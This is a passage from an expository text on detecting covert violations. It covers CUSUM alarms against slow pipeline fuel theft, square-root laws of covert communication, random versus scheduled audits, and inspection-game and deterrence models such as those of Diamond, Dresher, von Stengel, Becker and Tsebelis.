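- If γμ² settles at a constant, the delay is a fixed fraction of γ. At μ = 1/√γ it is about 0.563γ.
- If γμ² shrinks to zero, the delay is about γ, so the alarm comes no sooner than it would without a theft.

Ramtin and his co-authors call a violator covert if the detection delay is of the same order as γ. An alarm is then poor evidence of theft, because false alarms are nearly as frequent as true ones.

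Being as covert as possible does not pay, however. Once the delay has almost reached γ, it can hardly get any longer, and a slower theft just brings in less. The two formulas give these figures for γ = 1,000,000 minutes:

| Theft (litres a minute) | Average delay | Damage before detection (litres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 minutes | 24 |
| 0.1 | 25 hours | 150 |
| 0.01 | 42 days | 605 |
| 0.003 | 178 days | 767 |
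| 0.001 | 391 days | 564 |
| 0.0001 | 650 days | 94 |

The damage peaks at about 768 litres, when the thief takes about 0.0033 litres a minute. Ramtin and colleagues prove that the largest damage is of order √γ and that the thief causes it by stealing at a rate of order 1/√γ. Their formulas give a peak of about 0.77√γ litres for any γ, at a rate of about 3.3/√γ litres a minute.

An inspector who wants to cut the maximum damage to a tenth therefore has to accept a hundred times as many false alarms. Better meters are more effective, because the maximum damage is proportional to the standard deviation of the meter errors. Halving that standard deviation halves the maximum damage, which would otherwise take four times as many false alarms.

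### A detector tuned to the wrong rate

Each row of the table assumes a different detector, a CUSUM tuned to exactly the rate at which the thief steals in that row. This assumption favors the inspector. In practice, the inspector has to choose the chart's allowance before the thief chooses a rate, and the thief may find out what the allowance is.

The right allowance is half the rate of theft. A CUSUM tuned to 1 litre a minute therefore subtracts 0.5 litres a minute, and its threshold has to be 13.1 litres for γ to be a million minutes. Against a theft of less than 0.5 litres a minute, its value drifts downward on average. With *m* = μ − 0.5 and *h* = 13.1, a standard formula for random motion with a barrier at zero gives the delay as

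(2*mh* − 1 + *e*^(−2*mh*)) / (2*m*²)

The next table compares the damage under this chart with the damage under perfect tuning. Its last column is for a set of four charts.

| Theft (litres a minute) | CUSUM tuned to that rate | CUSUM tuned to 1 litre a minute | Four CUSUMs together, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 43 | 86 | 105 |
| 0.1 | 150 | 11,300 | 180 |
| 0.045 | 264 | 16,700 | 590 |
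| 0.01 | 605 | 8,000 | 870 |
| 0.003 | 767 | 2,800 | 1,570 |

The thief's best rate against the chart tuned to 1 litre a minute is about 0.045 litres a minute. At that rate the theft lasts 257 days on average and brings in about 16,700 litres, 22 times the worst case under perfect tuning. The worst damage also grows almost in proportion to γ rather than to its square root.

The same mistake does little harm when the false-alarm interval is short. The CUSUM for the powder store gives a false alarm about every 118 weeks and is tuned to a theft of 1 kg a week. A thief who takes 1 kg a week gets 6.4 kg on average before the alarm, and one who chooses the best rate, about 0.27 kg a week, gets about 10 kg. The mistake is dangerous in monitors that almost never give a false alarm, which are also the easiest for operators to work with.

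Running several CUSUMs side by side recovers most of the loss. The four in the last column are tuned to 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 litres a minute, and the operator reacts to whichever sounds first. If each chart kept its false-alarm interval of a million minutes, the set could give up to about four times as many false alarms, so the operator gives each chart an interval of four million minutes. This raises the threshold of the fastest chart from 13.1 to 14.5 litres, and a theft of 1 litre a minute lasts 27 minutes instead of 24. But no constant rate of theft now yields more than about 1,600 litres, because the slowest chart detects slow thefts that the single chart could not. Its allowance is only 0.0005 litres a minute, and its threshold is about 1,500 litres.

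Lorden also proposed a more thorough version, a generalised CUSUM that in effect tests every rate above some minimum at once. For large γ, its delay is about log γ / *D* at each of those rates, so to a first approximation, not knowing the rate adds no delay. Kazari, Kanellopoulos and Dán (2025), in *Quickest Detection of Adversarial Attacks Against Correlated Equilibria*, describe how to run it. The inspector keeps an ordinary CUSUM for the slowest rate and also checks the sums of the most recent readings over many window lengths. The number of windows grows as the minimum rate falls. With γ at a million and normally distributed errors, their formula gives about 2,500 windows for a minimum of 0.1 litres a minute and about 250,000 for 0.01.

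### The square-root law of covert communication

Radio engineers had already found the same square root. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) considers a sender, Alice, who wants to reach a receiver, Bob, without a warden, Willie, noticing that she is transmitting. Bob and Willie both receive her signal with random noise added. Willie listens for the duration of *n* symbols and then decides whether she was transmitting.

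A blind guesser's false-alarm and miss probabilities add up to 1. Bash and colleagues prove that if Alice knows a lower limit on the noise Willie hears, she can send Bob on the order of √*n* bits while keeping Willie's sum as close to 1 as she likes. If she tries to send more than that order, then as *n* grows, either Willie detects her with near certainty or Bob cannot decode the message reliably.

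The reason is that the Kullback–Leibler divergence grows as the square of Alice's power when that power is low. If *P* is her power as a fraction of the noise power, each symbol gives Willie evidence of about *P*²/4, so *n* symbols give him about *nP*²/4. To keep this total constant, Alice has to lower *P* in proportion to 1/√*n*, and her total energy *nP* then grows as √*n*. For example, Alice can transmit a million symbols at 0.028 percent of the noise power and keep Willie's error sum at 0.9 or above. With four million symbols, she has to halve the power but can use twice the total energy.

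Willie can enforce the limit with a simple power meter that averages what he receives, even if he knows nothing about how Alice encodes her messages. Alice and Bob need a secret codebook, because otherwise Willie could decode the signal just as Bob does. A fuel thief doesn't need such a secret because he sends no message.

The square-root law extends beyond radio. In *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection*, Wang, Wornell and Zheng (2015) prove it for a broad class of channels, provided the sender cannot mix its active signals so that their combined output has the same distribution as silence. A violator who can do this leaves no statistical trace, so the limit does not protect the inspector. For example, a thief could find a combination of actions whose effects on the meters look exactly like ordinary error.

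Willie's test resembles the cumulative-total test because he waits until a set time and judges all the data together. In *LPD Communication* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), he instead watches continuously, without knowing when a transmission might start. Alice chooses the power and duration of her transmission to send as much information as possible while keeping a high probability that Willie raises no alarm while she is transmitting.

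This goal is stricter than achieving a high average damage. Against the CUSUM tuned to 1 litre a minute, a thief at the best rate gets 16,700 litres on average, but the time until the alarm varies roughly as widely as the time between false alarms. A thief who accepts only a 10 percent risk of an alarm would have to stop after about 27 days, with about 1,760 litres. A violator who fears detection therefore does much less damage than the averages suggest, at least if it does not start again later.

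*On Covert Communication Against Sequential Change-Point Detection* (Huang, Wang and Poor, 2021) compares three detectors as γ grows. Alice can send more if Willie uses a limit on each observation or a moving average than if he uses a CUSUM. The pipeline example illustrates how large the difference can be. A limit on each reading must be set at 4.75 litres to give one false alarm in a million minutes. The thief then does best by stealing about 0.21 litres a minute, which yields about 76,000 litres before the alarm. A limit on each reading doesn't accumulate evidence, so a slow theft remains almost as hard to detect however long it lasts.

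Even so, a violator may find it hard to stay below such a limit for long. Vasantam, Towsley and Veeravalli (2022), in *Quickest Change Detection in the Presence of Transient Adversarial Attacks*, study a violator whose presence leaves a visible trace unless it spends resources on hiding. It has a stock *A* of these resources. If it spends θ per period, the trace gets fainter as θ rises, but the stock lasts only *A*/θ periods, after which the trace returns in full. The inspector puts a limit on each period's combined readings and has to raise an alarm within *K* periods. The violator's chance of escaping is

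*q*(θ)^*L* · *q*(0)^(*K* − *L*)

where *L* is the number of periods in which it hides, *q*(θ) is the chance of getting through such a period, and *q*(0) is the chance of getting through a period without hiding. Vasantam and his co-authors prove, for several ways in which *L* could depend on θ, that exactly one rate of spending is best for the violator.

The inspector can respond by adding sensors, because the violator then has to divide its resources among them. In one example with 15 periods, 25 sensors cut the violator's best chance of escape to below 5 percent. That example allows a false alarm in 10 percent of periods, which few operators would tolerate. An alarm that went off at random in 10 percent of periods would leave the violator only a 21 percent chance of escape over the same 15 periods.

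### What happens under other assumptions

The fuel thief's gain per period is proportional to the rate of theft, but other kinds of harm depend differently on the rate. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, let the harm per period be *D*^ρ, with ρ between 0 and 1. Since *D* is proportional to μ², harm proportional to the rate corresponds to ρ = 1/2. They prove that the largest damage is of order γ^(1 − ρ), again at rates for which γ*D* stays roughly constant. If γ rises ten-thousandfold, the largest damage rises a thousandfold when ρ = 1/4, a hundredfold when ρ = 1/2 and tenfold when ρ = 3/4.

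The pattern ends at ρ = 1, where harm per minute grows with the square of the rate. In the continuous-time formulas, damage then always increases with the rate, so the violator has no reason to go slowly, and the damage at any given rate grows only with the logarithm of γ. Slow violation is therefore mainly a problem where small steps add up, as with stolen fuel, and less of a problem where a small step does almost no harm.

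The 2026 paper also shows that these results do not depend on continuous observation. With separate readings, the CUSUM value usually jumps past its threshold instead of landing exactly on it, and no exact formulas exist. Ramtin and colleagues prove that this overshoot vanishes as the violation becomes fainter, under conditions they verify for normal data in which the violator changes the mean, the variance or both, and for exponentially distributed data, a common model of waiting times. In both cases, the old approximations for the CUSUM become exact in the limit.

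This analysis assumes that errors are independent and have a known average. If half of each minute's error carried over into the next minute, the variance of a long sum would triple. The operator would have to raise the threshold to keep γ at a million minutes, and the thief's maximum would rise by a factor of about 1.7. Errors that cancel over time, like those of intermediate stocktakings in nuclear accounting, help the inspector.

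The operator is worse off if it doesn't know the meters' average error. Suppose it knows only that this error is between 0 and 0.01 litres a minute. It cannot treat a steady loss of 0.01 litres a minute as theft, so if the meters happen to be accurate, a thief can take that much indefinitely, or 10,000 litres every million minutes, and the square-root limit no longer applies. Similarly, in radio, a sender can communicate covertly at a constant rate if the person trying to detect the transmission is uncertain about the strength of the noise, according to *Covert Communication with Finite Blocklength in AWGN Channels* (2017).

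Keeping γ secret from the violator does not help much, because the damage changes fairly little near the rate that maximizes it. A violator whose guess of γ is ten times too high or too low chooses a rate that is off by a factor of about three. Under perfect tuning, this error reduces the damage by only about a quarter.

The assumption of a constant rate favours the inspector most. A thief who can see the CUSUM value, for example because they work in the control room, can steal whenever it is at zero and pause whenever it is higher. At zero, the chart discards any further evidence of innocence, so a small theft only cancels evidence that would have been discarded anyway. In the continuous model, the CUSUM value then moves as it would without a theft. Against the chart tuned to 1 litre a minute, such a thief takes the full allowance of 0.5 litres a minute on average for the whole 23 months,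 or about 500,000 litres.

The set of four charts limits losses much better. Its slowest chart has such a small allowance that even a thief who sees all four values and changes pace at will takes at most about 3,500 litres on average, not counting one last large grab. No alarm can prevent that grab, because the alarm comes after the fuel is gone. The comparison suggests that an operator worried about insiders should care more about the size of the allowance than about how quickly the chart reacts to large thefts.

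### Best responses and equilibria

Most of these calculations are best responses, not equilibria. The thief gets the 16,700 litres by choosing the best rate against one particular chart. An operator who expected a theft at 0.045 litres a minute would not use that chart. The 768 litres come from the opposite order of moves, in which the thief commits to a rate and the inspector then tunes the CUSUM to it.

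No detector has a shorter worst-case delay than a properly tuned CUSUM, so a thief who steals at 0.0033 litres a minute and starts at the worst moment for the inspector can expect to take at least 768 litres, whatever detector the inspector uses. An inspector with the four charts can hold any constant-rate thief to about 1,600 litres. With γ at a million minutes and constant rates, the equilibrium damage therefore lies between these two figures. The inspector can avoid most of the loss from mistuning, but the damage still grows with the square root of γ.

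Kazari and colleagues analyse such a conflict as a zero-sum game. Their players repeatedly follow recommendations from a mediator, such as a server that suggests routes to drivers. An attacker takes over the recommendations to lower one player's payoffs. That player sees only its own payoffs and must decide when to stop and raise the alarm. The player incurs a fixed penalty *C* for a false alarm.

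The attacker chooses when to start and how to distort the recommendations. Kazari and his co-authors note that an attacker might want to do almost no harm per round and continue almost forever. They rule this out by requiring an average harm of at least ε per round, because real attackers have limited time. As *C* grows, the attacker can guarantee itself the most by doing exactly this minimum harm, which is the slowest pace allowed. It does so by multiplying the probability of each outcome by a factor that falls exponentially with the victim's payoff. No other distortion does as much harm for the same Kullback–Leibler divergence. The defender's best reply is Lorden's generalised CUSUM.

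The minimum rate ε determines how bad the result is for the defender. With a fixed ε, the damage grows only with the logarithm of γ, as in Lorden's original result. Rates of order 1/√γ fall below any fixed minimum as γ grows, so the assumption excludes the attacks that Ramtin and colleagues found most harmful. In the pipeline example, a minimum rate of 0.1 litres a minute would limit the damage to 150 litres under perfect tuning, but the physics of a pipeline imposes no such minimum. A deadline effectively does, because a thief who has to leave after a month cannot use a rate that becomes worthwhile only after half a year.

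The game also gives a reason to choose a particular γ, which the other models take as given. In the defender's best strategy, γ is roughly *C* divided by the defender's normal payoff per round. If a false alarm wipes out the payoff from a million ordinary rounds, the defender should accept about one false alarm per million rounds.

Kazari and his co-authors do not establish a full equilibrium. Their guarantee for the defender covers only attacks from the exponential family. They point out that an attacker who knew the defender was using the generalised CUSUM might do more harm with a distortion outside that family. In their model, the attacker must also keep the same distortion throughout, so it cannot pause when evidence against it mounts.

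Full equilibria are easier to find when time plays no part. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) model a defender who chooses a rule for telling attacks from normal behaviour and an attacker who weighs the benefit of a stronger attack against the penalty for being detected. They give an efficient method for computing all the Nash equilibria. Their attacker is penalised when detected, whereas the pipeline thief only has to stop. If the thief faced a penalty too, he might steal less fuel to lower the risk, or not steal at all.

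## Random audits compared with fixed schedules

A violator who keeps the readings close to normal can delay an alarm for a long time. Going slowly doesn't give the same protection against an audit in which the inspector visits the plant, counts the stock and finds whatever has gone missing so far. But a violator who knows the date of the audit can plan around it. Few inspectors can carry out many audits, so they have to decide whether to hold them on fixed dates or at random. How much surprise helps, if at all, depends on what the violator can see and on whether a violation leaves a lasting trace.

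### One hidden inspection

Suppose a year runs from time 0 to time 1 and ends with a stocktaking that finds any violation. The inspector can make one extra check during the year, which also finds any violation that has already begun. The violator decides when to begin and wants the violation to go undiscovered for as long as possible. The violator cannot see the check, perhaps because the inspector only looks through the recordings of a remote camera.

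If the inspector always checks at 0.5, the violator can begin at 0 and go undetected until 0.5, or begin just after 0.5 and go undetected until the end. The delay is 0.5 either way. Any other fixed date makes one of these delays longer, so the inspector can't do better than 0.5 with a fixed date.

Not every random date improves on this. If the inspector picks a date uniformly from the whole year, a violator who begins at 0 still lasts 0.5 on average. The inspector has to choose the odds so that no starting time is better than the others. Let *q*(*s*) be the probability density of a check at time *s*, and suppose that a violator who could begin at *s* considers waiting for a further short time d*s*. Waiting shortens the violation by d*s*. But with probability *q*(*s*)d*s* the check falls within that short time, and the violator then has a free run of length 1 − *s* instead of almost immediate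 discovery. The gain and the loss are equal if

(1 − *s*) · *q*(*s*) = 1, so *q*(*s*) = 1/(1 − *s*)

The total probability of a check by time *b* is then −ln(1 − *b*), which reaches 1 at *b* = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. The inspector therefore never checks later than that. A violator who begins at 0.63 goes undetected until the end of the year, a delay of 1/e, or about 0.37. Starting earlier gives the same average delay, and starting later gives a shorter one.

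The violator can also guarantee itself 0.37. It begins at time 0 with probability 1/e and otherwise at a random time before 0.63, with the time chosen so that its chance of having begun by time *s* is 1/(e(1 − *s*)). Diamond published this solution in 1982, extending a reliability problem in which a machine fails at an unknown time.

Diamond also solved the game for any number of checks. The table compares the worst average delays, as fractions of a year, using results from Avenhaus and Krieger.

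| Checks per year | Evenly spaced, known dates | Best hidden random dates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.368 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.214 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.150 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.048 |

With *k* checks, known dates give 1/(*k* + 1), and hidden dates give very nearly 1/(2*k* + 2/3). Keeping the dates secret therefore helps about as much as doubling the number of checks. The inspector needs only one random number, which sets all the dates and puts each check in its own part of the year.

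This schedule is much more regular than one that gives every day the same chance of a check. When checks are frequent, they are nearly evenly spaced and only their starting point is random, so a violator who cannot see them begins, on average, in the middle of a gap. If every day had the same chance of a check, the average wait for the next one would again be a full gap, and the advantage over known dates would disappear.

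### When the violator can see the inspections

In Diamond's model, the inspector and violator both plan at the start of the year. In the other cases that Avenhaus and Krieger distinguish, one or both can adjust their plans during the year. The value of surprise depends most on whether the violator can adjust.

Staff at a plant usually notice an inspector. Suppose the violator tosses a coin at the start of the year to decide whether to begin at once (heads) or wait until the inspector has left (tails). A visit at time *t* gives a delay of *t* after heads and 1 − *t* after tails, which averages 0.5 for every *t*. No schedule can bring the average delay below 0.5, and a visit at the midpoint achieves it even if everyone knows the date.

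With *k* visible visits, the best result is 1/(*k* + 1), the same as for known dates in the table. The inspector can randomize the dates around the same averages, but this doesn't change the result. Random visits are also less practical, because an inspector may not get into a plant on a Sunday at 2:17 a.m., to use an example from Avenhaus and Krieger, and unannounced visits burden the operator. These drawbacks favour a published calendar when the staff can see every visit.

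A visit that can miss a violation should come earlier, to offset the chance that a violation begun at time 0 goes undetected all year. If one visible visit finds only half of all violations, the best date is one third of the way through the year, and the average delay is two thirds of a year. In general, if each visit misses a violation with probability β, *k* visits give an average delay of 1/(1 + *k*(1 − β)) years, so ten visits that each miss half of all violations give the same delay as five perfect ones.

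Keeping the inspection date secret can also make a violator comply when a known date would not. In a version of the game where the violator may choose to comply and the final stocktaking always leads to a penalty, a visit on a known date deters violation only if the penalty exceeds half of the gain from a full year's violation, while a hidden random visit needs a penalty of only 37 percent of that gain.

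### Hidden inspections with errors

*Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* (Rothenstein and Zamir, 2002) studies a case between these two, in which the inspection is usually hidden but sometimes revealed. In its example, an environmental agency can test the water near a plant only once. The test raises a false alarm with probability α and misses a violation with probability β. After any alarm, a closer investigation shows both sides whether it was false. If it was, the operator knows that the agency has used its only test and starts polluting at once.

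In equilibrium, the last possible date for the check is

*b* = 1 − (1 − α)^((1 − β)/α)

and the average delay is

[α + (1 − α)(1 − β)(1 − *b*)] / (1 − β + α)

As both kinds of error disappear, the delay returns to Diamond's 1/e. The formula gives these delays for other error rates:

| Chance of a false alarm | No violations missed | Half of violations missed |
|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 0.368 | 0.607 |
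| 5% | 0.372 | 0.608 |
| 20% | 0.385 | 0.613 |
| 100% | 0.500 | 0.667 |

The bottom row matches the results for a visible visit because, if every check of an honest operator raises a false alarm, the operator always learns that the check is over.

In this table, missed violations lengthen the delay before detection far more than false alarms do, and they also make hiding the audit date less valuable. With perfect checks, hiding the date cuts the delay from 0.5 to 0.37, or about a quarter. If the check misses half of all violations, the reduction is only 9 percent. However, Rothenstein and Zamir count only the time until detection, not the harm a false alarm itself causes.

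### Violations that leave no trace

In all these games, a late check still finds an early violation, whereas a customs patrol misses a boat that has already crossed. If the patrol follows a known schedule, the smuggler crosses on another night, so the inspector needs to patrol at random times even if the smuggler can see every patrol.

Dresher's 1962 game models this situation with *n* days and *m* inspections left and a violator who wants to commit one violation. The violator sees each inspection, so it knows how many are left. It gets 1 for an uncaught violation, −1 for a caught one, and 0 for complying throughout. The game is zero-sum.

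Write *w*(*n*, *m*) for the violator's expected gain. With no inspections left, *w* is 1, because the violator can act safely. With an inspection for every remaining day, *w* is 0, because it does best to comply. In between, today's choices lead to these gains for the violator:

| | Violator waits | Violator acts today |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector inspects today** | *w*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1) | −1 |
| **Inspector saves the inspection** | *w*(*n* − 1, *m*) | 1 |

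Each game thus depends on games that are one day shorter, so one can solve them backwards from the last day. With three days and one inspection, the first case to solve is the one where two days remain and the inspection is unused. If the inspector uses it today with probability *p*, the violator's payoff from waiting is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, an average of *p*. The average payoff from acting today is 1 − 2*p*. The two are equal at *p* = 1/3, so *w*(2, 1) = 1/3.

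On the first of the three days, a violator who waits gets 1 if the inspector uses up the inspection and 1/3 if not, for an average of *p* + (1 − *p*)/3. A violator who acts still gets an average of 1 − 2*p*. These are equal at *p* = 1/4, which gives *w*(3, 1) = 1/2.

The inspector uses the inspection on the first day with probability 1/4, on the second with probability 1/4, and on the third with probability 1/2. The violator acts on the first day with probability 1/4. If neither player acts that day, the violator acts on the second with probability 1/3. Once it sees that the inspection has been used, it acts without risk. Overall, the violator succeeds with probability 5/8, is caught with probability 1/8, and complies throughout with probability 1/4.

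If the inspection day were fixed and known, the violator would gain 1 for certain, so randomizing the day halves its gain. If the violator also could not tell whether the inspector had already come, the inspector could choose each day with probability 1/3 and limit the gain to 1/3.

Von Stengel solves the game for any number of days, inspections and planned violations. Let the first successful violation bring *R*₁, the second *R*₂, and so on up to the *k*th, and let a caught violation cost *b* times what it would have brought. The violator keeps its earlier gains when caught, but the game ends. Define

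*s*(*n*, *m*) = the sum of C(*n*, *i*) · *b*^(*m* − *i*) for *i* from 0 to *m*

*t*(*n*, *m*, *k*) = the sum of *R*ᵢ · C(*n* − *i*, *m*) for *i* from 1 to *k*

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* days out of *n*. The violator's expected gain is *t*(*n*, *m*, *k*)/*s*(*n*, *m*), and the inspector inspects today with probability

*p* = *s*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1)/*s*(*n*, *m*)

For three days, one inspection, one violation and *b* = 1, this gives 2/4 and 1/4, matching the calculation by hand. Over twelve months with three inspections, a violator who plans one theft worth 1 gains 0.55 on average, and one who plans three such thefts gains 1.23. In both cases, the inspector has a 22 percent chance of inspecting in the first month, because *p* does not depend on the number of planned violations or their rewards.

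An inspector who stays at home does not learn whether a theft took place that day, but the case with two days and one inspection left shows why the inspector does not need to know. Suppose the inspection happens on the first day with probability *p*, the next theft would bring *r*, and getting caught would cost *f*. Waiting then brings the thief *pr* on average, and acting brings (1 − *p*)*r* − *pf*. These are equal when *p* = 1/(2 + *f*/*r*). This probability depends only on the ratio *f*/*r*, so if the penalty is the same multiple of the reward for every theft, the inspector does not need to know which theft comes next. If the thief has already finished, there is nothing left to catch, so the inspector loses nothing by acting as if another theft were still to come.

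Von Stengel proves that this proportional penalty is both necessary and sufficient, but finds no simple intuition for why it works with any number of inspections. The condition is demanding because if the last theft completes the material for a bomb and is worth far more than the others, the penalty for attempting it has to be larger by the same factor. With a flat penalty for every theft, the inspector's best odds would depend on how much the thief already has.

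### When a fixed schedule is cheaper

Inspections can also keep people working, and the cheapest schedule for this depends on the effect of the work. Suppose a funder pays a researcher 1 a year until the project produces a breakthrough. Honest work takes 2.5 years on average to produce one, and stalling never does. If the researcher discounts future income at 10 percent a year, honest work is worth 2 in total and stalling forever is worth 10. An inspection reveals any past stalling, in which case the funder ends the project.

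With fixed inspections every τ years, the value of stalling until the next one is 10(1 − *e*^(−0.1τ)). This equals 2 when τ is 2.23, so the funder has to inspect every 2.23 years. With random inspections at a constant rate *a*, the value of stalling is 1/(0.1 + *a*), which equals 2 when *a* is 0.4, or one inspection every 2.5 years on average.

The random schedule costs the funder more, even though its gaps between inspections are longer. An honest researcher has a 59 percent chance of finishing before the first fixed inspection is due, so the funder pays for an average of only 0.69 inspections per honest project with fixed dates, compared with 1 under the random schedule. The threat of a late inspection costs the funder little, because honest researchers have often finished by then while a staller is still there. Random schedules sometimes call for early inspections, when most honest researchers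 are still at work.

Suppose a plant's head of maintenance can earn 1 a year by honest work or 6 a year by pocketing the repair budget. Without repairs, the plant breaks down after 2.5 years on average, which ends the job. With the same discounting, honest work is worth 10 and pocketing the money is worth 12. To deter the theft, fixed inspections have to come every 3.6 years, but random ones only every 10 years on average.

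A late inspection does little to deter theft in this case, because the plant will probably have broken down before then. Under a fixed schedule, the head of maintenance is most tempted to steal just after an inspection, when the next one is furthest away, so the gap between inspections has to be short enough to deter theft even then. A constant daily chance of inspection keeps the risk of an early visit equally high at all times. Concentrating inspections very early or very late would not work, because once the early dates had passed, the head of maintenance would know it was safe to steal.

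More generally, if an inspection reveals all past neglect, fixed dates are cheapest when work mainly speeds up breakthroughs, and inspections at a constant random rate are cheapest when it mainly prevents breakdowns. If the two effects are equal, both schedules cost the same. This follows from how the loss that an inspection on a given date would impose on someone who shirks varies with the funder's expected cost of inspecting then. For the researcher, the loss is a concave function of the cost, so one certain date would impose a larger loss than a lottery over dates with the same average cost. For the maintenance job, the function is convex, so the lottery would impose the larger loss.

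Imperfect inspections give another reason to space visits apart, because a second visit soon after the first is unlikely to find anything new. Fixed dates then remain best for some maintenance work too, if neglect does not raise the risk of a breakdown too much. If neglect raises the risk more, the cheapest schedule begins with a period without inspections. A visit may take place at the end of that period, and if it does not, visits follow at random times with a constant average rate. Randomness becomes more useful again if good behaviour soon erases the evidence of neglect, as when a student crams for an announced exam.

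*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) derives a schedule of the same form for a different reason. It models a regulator who inspects a firm and publishes its current quality. The firm earns more when its reputation is better, and its effort affects its future quality. Random inspections at a constant rate are best if the regulator mainly wants to motivate effort. Periodic reviews are best if the regulator mainly wants information, because inspecting again soon after a visit reveals little.

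If both aims matter, the regulator leaves each firm alone for a time after inspecting it. When that period ends, it inspects some firms and moves the rest into a pool from which it draws at random. Varas and colleagues cite restaurant hygiene checks as a typical use of random visits and aircraft safety checks as a typical use of scheduled ones. Their model leaves out fines, so it fits firms that care about their reputation better than it fits thieves.

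### Adding audits to an alarm

A thief on a monitored pipeline is in a similar position to the dishonest head of maintenance, because the alarm may end the theft before the next audit. In the earlier pipeline example, there was one false alarm in a million minutes on average. The thief's best constant rate against a CUSUM tuned to that rate was about 0.0033 litres a minute, which brought in about 768 litres before the alarm. Suppose the operator now adds audits with a chance of 1 in 1,000 every minute, and that an audit always finds a theft that has begun.

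A thief who takes μ litres a minute can expect to take 1,000μ litres before the first audit, which is only 3.3 litres at 0.0033 litres a minute. Stealing slowly still delays the alarm, but with random audits it no longer prolongs the theft by much. A faster thief takes more before the audit but sets off the alarm sooner. At about 0.126 litres a minute, the audit and the alarm each limit the theft to about 126 litres, so no constant rate yields more than that on average.

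The actual damage is lower, because the theft ends at whichever comes first, the alarm or the audit. If *a* is the chance of an audit per minute and *T* is the time until the alarm, the average damage is

(μ/*a*) · (1 − the average of *e*^(−*aT*))

With the continuous-time CUSUM used for the earlier figures, this peaks at about 76 litres, for a theft of 0.13 litres a minute.

Most of this reduction comes from how often the audits happen. Audits exactly 1,000 minutes apart would also hold the average damage to 126 litres or less, even if the thief began just after one. Random timing lowers the average further because early audits save more fuel than late ones lose. The alarm often rings before a late audit anyway. Randomness matters much more if the thief can disappear, because someone who knows the date of the audit can take fuel until the day before and then leave.

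Audits also limit the damage from a badly chosen alarm. Against a CUSUM tuned to 1 litre a minute, a thief stealing at a constant rate could take at most about 16,700 litres without the audits and about 216 with them. An insider who watched the chart and stole only when its value was zero could take about 500,000 litres, which the audits cut to about 500.

This protection requires 1,000 audits every million minutes. If the operator responds to every alarm with a full audit, a false alarm has the same effect as a random audit, because it also comes at an unplanned time and exposes any theft in progress. With a CUSUM tuned to the thief's rate, the operator could also reach 76 litres by lowering the threshold until false alarms came about every 9,800 minutes. That would take about 100 investigations per million minutes instead of 1,000.

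Separate audits are the better choice if they are much less burdensome than responding to an alarm. This may be so where an alarm amounts to an accusation, since a random audit accuses nobody. Separate audits are also more attractive if the operator doubts the alarm's settings. If the insider steals only when the chart is at zero, the readings provide no extra evidence of theft, and an investigation after a false alarm is worth no more than a random audit.

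All these figures assume that audits find thefts of any size. The next table relaxes this assumption for the CUSUM tuned to the thief's rate. It gives upper limits on the average damage, calculated in the same way as the 126 litres.

| What the audits miss | Most the thief can take (litres) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 126 |
| Half of all thefts, at random and whatever their rate | 170 |
| Every theft below 0.0001 litres a minute | 126 |
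| Every theft below 0.001 litres a minute | 564 |
| Every theft below 0.004 litres a minute | 768 |
| Every theft until 200 litres are missing | 250 |

Random misses do little harm because the thief has to get past one audit after another, but a blind spot for slow thefts is much worse. If auditors look for a leak with instruments that cannot detect a flow below 0.004 litres a minute, the thief steals at 0.0033 litres a minute and the audits achieve nothing. Auditors who instead measure how much fuel is missing can overlook a small loss, but a slow theft eventually adds up to one they can detect. In the last row, the audits find nothing until 200 litres have gone, yet they cut the maximum damage from 768 litres to about 250.

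## Deterrence by penalties and announced inspection rules

When the alarm sounds on the monitored pipeline, the fuel thief loses only the chance to keep stealing. Alarms and audits limit how much the thief can take, but stealing still pays better than honesty. To deter theft, the operator needs a penalty large and likely enough to leave a thief worse off on average than an honest person.

### Becker's calculation and Tsebelis's objection

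The standard account of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treats crime as an ordinary choice under risk. People offend if they expect more from the offence than from any other use of their time and resources. Suppose an offence brings an income *Y*, and with probability *p* the courts convict the offender and impose a penalty worth *f*. The offender's expected utility is

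*p* · *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) · *U*(*Y*)

where *U* measures how much the person values each amount. Raising either *p* or *f* makes the offence less attractive.

A risk-neutral offender cares only about the average amount of money, so only the product *pf* matters. A 1 percent chance of a fine of 1,000 deters as well as a 10 percent chance of a fine of 100. The rare, heavy fine costs society less, because catching more offenders takes more police and courts, while a larger fine only transfers more money. Becker concludes that a very low chance of conviction with a very high penalty is the cheapest policy against risk-neutral offenders, and all the more so against those who dislike risk. Offenders who like risk respond more to the probability than to the penalty. In Becker's theory, if certainty deters more than severity, as judges commonly believe, then offenders like risk.

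In the four-cell inspection game, where the penalty is 4, violating loses money on average once the chance of inspection exceeds 0.2. If the penalty rises to 9, any chance above 0.1 is enough. An inspector who raised the penalty to 9 and kept inspecting one time in five would therefore expect violations to stop.

In *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, Tsebelis (1989) objects that the inspector will not keep inspecting at the same rate. Someone without an umbrella can treat the chance of rain as given because the weather doesn't respond to umbrellas, but police do respond to speeding. Tsebelis uses the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for treating a rational opponent like the weather.

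With a penalty of 9, the violator is indifferent when 1 − 10*p* = 0, which gives an inspection rate of 0.1. The violation rate stays at 0.1 because it depends on the inspector's own losses, which have not changed. The heavier penalty halves the number of inspections, so nine violations in ten now succeed instead of eight. Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, used this result to argue against the usual advice to reduce crime by raising penalties.

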